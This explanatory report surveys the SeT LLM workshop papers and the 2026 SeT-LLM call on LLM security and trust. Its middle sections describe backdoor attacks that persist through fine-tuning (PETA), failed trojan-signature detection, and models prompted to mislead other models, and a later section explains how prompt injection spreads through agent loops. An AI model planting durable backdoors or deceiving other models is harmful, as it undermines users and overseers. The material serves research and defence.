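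The poster was right that safety training is easy to undo and that unlearning needed to be tested against fine-tuning. Such tests have since become routine. The poster's claim that fine-tuning could not recover the knowledge was too strong, judging by how most unlearning methods have performed since. TAR made recovery harder in most of the attacks its developers tried, but it greatly reduced the model's general ability.

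### Backdoors that leave no visible mark

Unlearning can also have a side effect that resembles a backdoor. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes research in which models had learned to treat words from the unlearned material as triggers, so they gave worse answers to harmless questions containing any of those words. This was an unintended result of training, but two of the workshop's papers dealt with deliberately planted backdoors.

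*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, an oral presentation by Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, examined whether a buyer could detect a backdoor from a model's weights alone, without the trigger or the poisoned training data. A 2021 study by Fields and co-authors had found that this worked for several kinds of image classifier. The last layer of a classifier has a set of weights for each possible category. In models with a backdoor, the weights for the attacker's target category had a noticeably different distribution from the rest, which the study called a trojan signature.

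Hussain and colleagues looked for such signatures in models that read program code. The models' two tasks were to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing and whether a piece of code has a defect. A backdoor in the second task could make a model pass faulty code as sound whenever the trigger appears. They analysed nine models with backdoors and did not find the signatures. To make detection easier, they also froze the pre-trained weights during the poisoned fine-tuning. This should have forced the backdoor into the remaining weights, including the ones they were inspecting, but the signatures still didn't appear.

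The paper is a useful warning to anyone who hoped to scan downloaded models with little effort, but its scope is narrow. Tests on nine models and two tasks can show that this method is unreliable for code models, but not that every method based on weights will fail. We also can't learn much from classifiers with two possible answers about models that write text, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

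Hong and Wang's attack, PETA, plants a backdoor in a model that the attacker expects someone else to adapt with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It solves two problems together, one that puts the backdoor into the weights and one that simulates the victim's later fine-tuning, so that the backdoor persists and the model still does its ordinary job well. TAR has almost the same structure. It also simulates someone else's fine-tuning and chooses weights that will withstand it, but it does so to protect a safeguard rather than a backdoor. Research on making safeguards durable may therefore be of some use to people who want durable backdoors.

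### Judging and explaining answers

People usually check whether a model's answer is true by comparing it with a reference text, but for many questions none is available. *TrustScore* (Zheng, 2024) proposed judging an answer by behavioural consistency, meaning whether it agrees with what the model otherwise appears to know. An invented answer is less likely to fit the model's other behaviour than one based on real knowledge. TrustScore's ratings correlated strongly with human judgments. They did better than existing measures that need no reference and about as well as those that use one.

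But a consistent answer can still be false. A model that learned a common misconception in training may repeat it no matter how the question is worded, and TrustScore would then rate the answer as trustworthy. Combining TrustScore with a fact-checking system can catch such cases, but this requires outside evidence, which TrustScore alone does not need.

It also matters how firmly a model holds on to what it knows. In the poster *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse asked three sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to argue for wrong answers to MMLU questions, and collected more than 10,000 misleading explanations. They then gave these explanations to models that were answering the same questions. All the models were significantly deceived. The full paper, *An Assessment of Model on Model Deception* (2024), uses this measure:

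deception rate = questions on which the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one ÷ all questions

Models that were weak compared with their deceiver tended to have higher deception rates. The correlation between relative capability and deception rate was moderate, at below −0.45. At −0.45, relative capability would account for only about a fifth of the variation. The formula probably understates the difference between weaker and stronger models, because a model can only be deceived on questions it first answered correctly. A model that gets 45% of the questions right on its own can't have a deception rate above 45%, while one that gets 70% right could reach 70%. Dividing by the number of questions each model first answered correctly would have made the comparison fairer.

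The experiment measured how well models resist bad arguments. It didn't measure how often models deceive without being asked, because the researchers had requested every misleading explanation. The result matters for research that uses one LLM to judge another, as much of the work on jailbreaks does. A judge may accept a wrong answer after reading a confident, well-written defence of it, particularly if the judge is the weaker model.

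Another way to decide whether to trust an answer is to identify which parts of the input produced it. LIME, a widely used explanation method, repeatedly removes words from an input, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply it to models of any size. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, 2024) examined whether the explanations improve as models grow. It tested four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a language model that classifies text, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

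Larger models gave more accurate answers, but their explanations agreed no better with human ones. Heyen and four co-authors took this as a sign that LIME's explanations become less true to the model's inner workings as it grows. That is plausible, but a larger model may also reach the right answer using words that people wouldn't pick, and then an accurate explanation would disagree with the human one. Deciding between these readings takes a good measure of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the model's real decision process, and the paper reports that the existing measures had limitations on the sentence task. DeBERTaV3 is also far smaller than the chatbots that the workshop's other papers studied, so the trend may not continue at their scale.

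The papers confirmed as accepted clearly cover five of the eleven topics in SeT LLM's call: adversarial attacks, backdoors, reliability, interpretability and fact verification. The work on unlearning is also relevant to the security of deployed models. None of the confirmed papers is mainly about privacy leakage, copyright, plagiarism or toxic speech, but they are only a sample of the programme, so other accepted papers may well have covered those topics.

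## Did the workshop recur, and how had its subject changed?

Four of the 2024 organizers announced another workshop, called SeT-LLM, for the KDD 2026 conference, which ran from 9 to 13 August on Jeju Island, South Korea. The new call gave much more space to agents, LLMs that use tools and act on someone's behalf. It is uncertain whether the workshop took place, and no record of a 2025 edition was found.

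### Half a day at a data-mining conference

KDD is a yearly conference on knowledge discovery and data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, runs the conference, which grew out of workshops that began in 1989. Amazon Science's *KDD 2026* (2026), a page about the company's part in the conference, describes KDD as a forum for researchers and practitioners from academia, industry and government. According to KDD's *Research Track*, authors had to choose between a research track and one for applied data science.

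The main difference from ICLR, as the applied track suggests, is that many people at KDD want to know how to make a model work on an organisation's data, while most ICLR papers are about how models learn. Amazon's events in Jeju covered topics including film recommendations, online marketplaces and fraud. KDD's *The 1st International Workshop on AI Data Scientist* (2026) was about systems that help with or automate the main stages of data science. An LLM in such a system may read records written by strangers, such as product reviews, which exposes it to prompt injection.

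The organizers opened their introduction on the 2024 SeT LLM site with the use of LLMs in translation, question answering and dialogue. On the 2026 SeT-LLM site, they described LLMs as core components of systems that explore data, support decisions and reason over large, varied datasets.

Jinghui Chen, Ting Wang, Jieyu Zhao and Chaowei Xiao returned from the 2024 team. Lu Lin of Penn State University, Jian Kang of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, and Michael Johnston of Amazon joined them. Xiao now listed both Nvidia and Johns Hopkins University as affiliations. The 2024 site had listed only university affiliations, so the new team had closer ties to industry.

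Most of the rules stayed the same, including the four-page limit, double-blind review and non-archival acceptance. However, the organizers switched to the ACM's two-column format, which fits much more text on a page than ICLR's, and planned to post accepted papers on the workshop's own site instead of OpenReview. They also allowed 30 days for review, compared with 13 in 2024. Submissions closed on 5 June and decisions were due on 5 July.

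The 2026 meeting was to be much shorter, running from 9:00 to 12:35 on either 9 or 10 August, while the 2024 workshop had a room for eight hours. The 2026 programme had three half-hour invited talks and a half-hour panel. It also set aside 55 minutes for talks on accepted papers and 30 minutes for their posters, during the coffee break.

In June 2026 the site still listed the invited speakers as "to be announced". KDD itself went ahead, and UBC Computer Science (2026) reported in late August on its researchers' success there. But no list of SeT-LLM's speakers or accepted papers was found, nor any account of the day. Amazon Science's page lists several KDD workshops but not SeT-LLM, although one organizer worked at Amazon. This is only weak evidence of a cancellation, because the page doesn't cover the whole conference. The workshop probably took place, since organizers seldom cancel one after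 calling for papers, but this is a guess.

### From eleven topics to seven

The 2026 call includes an introduction and a list of seven topics. The table shows what happened to each of the eleven topics from 2024.

| Topic in 2024 | Place in the 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Two topics: evaluation, and robustness and reliability |
| Privacy leakage | A topic, now with data governance and secure fine-tuning |
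| Adversarial attacks | Part of the security topic |
| Security of deployment | Part of the security topic |
| Toxic speech | Introduction only; the nearest topic is alignment and safety |
| Backdoors | Introduction only |
| Interpretability | Introduction only |
| Copyright protection | Introduction only |
| Plagiarism | Introduction only |
| New learning paradigms | Introduction only |
| Fact verification | Not mentioned |

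Ten of the eleven topics therefore still appear somewhere in the text, several in almost the same words. The organizers said in both years that their lists were not exhaustive, so a paper on backdoors would still have been welcome in 2026, though researchers would have found less encouragement in the list to submit one.

Fact verification is the only subject that disappeared completely. Some work on it would still have fit under evaluation, which now included uncertainty estimation and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Such a model may still be wrong, but users can tell from its confidence which answers to check.

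The security topic now explicitly included jailbreaks and prompt injection. It also included unsafe tool use and model stealing, in which someone copies a model, for example by training another model on its answers. Under robustness, the organizers asked for work on failures over long inputs and on retrieval, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. One topic covered alignment and safety, including how well people can control a model, and another covered applications in fields such as healthcare, education and law. The seventh topic was the security and safety of agents, including the risks of several agents working together.

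### Why agents needed their own topic

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes a request to use a tool, perhaps to search the web or edit a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this continues until it signals that it has finished.

This makes prompt injection more dangerous. A chatbot that follows an instruction hidden in a web page may give a bad answer, while an agent may send an email or delete a file. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a hidden instruction can spread between them. The loop also produces very long inputs, because every result stays in the text unless the system removes it.

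Small error rates also matter more in a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, then

probability of completing *n* steps = *p*ⁿ

With *p* at 98%, an agent would complete a 50-step task only about 36% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed. But it shows why a model reliable enough to answer single questions may not be reliable enough to work alone.

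By 2026 people were using agents for real work on a large scale. Another KDD workshop, on software engineering with agents, centered on a dataset of more than a million pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub Copilot, according to Amazon Science. Someone has to decide whether to accept each change, and a harmful one could affect everyone who uses the software.

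Another KDD workshop, the *Workshop on Evaluation and Trustworthiness of Agentic AI* (2026), also responded to this. Its organizers argued that testing before release is insufficient for agents that plan and act in open-ended settings, and wanted more monitoring afterwards. An agent may behave differently each time it runs, and often there is no agreed right answer to compare its work with. The company that provides the underlying model may also update it, so the agent people use may no longer be the one that was tested. Amazon Science dates this workshop to 9 August, one of the two possible days for SeT-LLM.

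Changes in how people used LLMs explain only part of the difference between the two calls. Researchers were already working on agents in 2024, when ICLR held a separate workshop on them the same day as SeT LLM. The organizers had also moved to a conference whose audience builds systems around models, which was another reason to ask for papers on tools, retrieval and applications.

### Other workshops on the same subject

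SeT LLM had close competitors from the start. One of them, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, met at ICLR on the same day in 2024. ICLR's site has an entry for that workshop's *Invited Talk 1* by Lilian Weng (2024), who was then at OpenAI, but the ICLR programme lists no talks by SeT LLM's invited speakers.

The nearest equivalent to SeT LLM at ICLR 2025 was *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (ICLR, 2025), held on 28 April. It had seven organizers, three of them from the software company Adobe and none from the SeT LLM team. Its eight topics included unlearning, fairness, and guardrails and regulation, none of which SeT LLM's call had named. ICLR's programme for *Building Trust* lists more than 90 papers and five invited speakers, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

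None of the eight topics mentioned agents, but several accepted papers were about them. *Harmful Helper* was about web agents that carry out malicious tasks, *ToolScan* classified the errors that models make when using tools, and another paper dealt with monitoring agents for harm that depends on a sequence of actions. A call for papers therefore doesn't show everything a workshop covers, and SeT-LLM's accepted papers from 2026 would be better evidence of how its subject had changed. The programme also included *CleanGen*, a defence against backdoors whose authors included Zhangchen Xu and Fengqing Jiang, who also worked on SafeDecoding.

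Another workshop on LLM security took place in Vienna in August 2025, as part of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Unlike SeT LLM, it published its papers formally, in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on LLM Security (LLMSEC)*, edited by Derczynski, Novikova and Chen (2025).

Organizers usually have to compete for a place each time, so a workshop can easily miss a year. NeurIPS (2026), another leading machine learning conference, accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for December 2026. There is no evidence of whether the SeT LLM team applied to hold a workshop in 2025.

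TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy natural language processing, has met every year since 2021, so its organizers can trace how research changed. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Interpretability to Control* by reviewing all 144 papers in the workshop's proceedings, which grew from 8 papers a year to 41. One of the researchers and two LLMs sorted the papers by subject, and a paper could count under several. The table combines their yearly figures into two-year totals.

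| Subject | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| Explainability | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Fairness and bias | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Ethics and safety | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Privacy | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The numbers are approximate. All three labellers agreed completely on only 87 papers, and the human labeller decided the rest. The review gives the number of explainability papers in 2026 as 13 in one place and 11 in another. But about 2,000 papers from the field's main conferences had a similar mix of subjects, so the trends are probably not limited to TrustNLP.

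Gupta and colleagues concluded that research on trust follows new capabilities. Papers on robustness and truthfulness first appeared in the 2023 proceedings, after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. SeT-LLM's turn towards agents fits this pattern, but its other changes do not match TrustNLP's figures as well. Truthfulness and explainability were the two most common subjects at TrustNLP in 2026, when the SeT-LLM organizers dropped fact verification and moved interpretability to their introduction. They kept privacy as a separate topic, though only one TrustNLP paper that year was about it. The shorter list probably reflects the organizers' interests and KDD's audience more than it reflects which subjects were in decline.

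Explainability recovered at TrustNLP because researchers had new methods. Earlier work mostly related a model's output to words in its input, as LIME does. By 2026 many researchers were examining a model's internal activations and changing them to see what happened. That year's proceedings also addressed the problem behind SeT LLM's unlearning poster, that further training can undo a model's safeguards. According to the review, one paper proved that a model can pass every test of its answers and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking training update.

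Gupta and colleagues could do this kind of count because TrustNLP publishes proceedings. TrustNLP (2025) also accepted papers that were under review or already accepted at other venues, but it left them out of the proceedings, and the review excluded them. All of SeT LLM's papers were non-archival, so a review with the same rule would have excluded them all.
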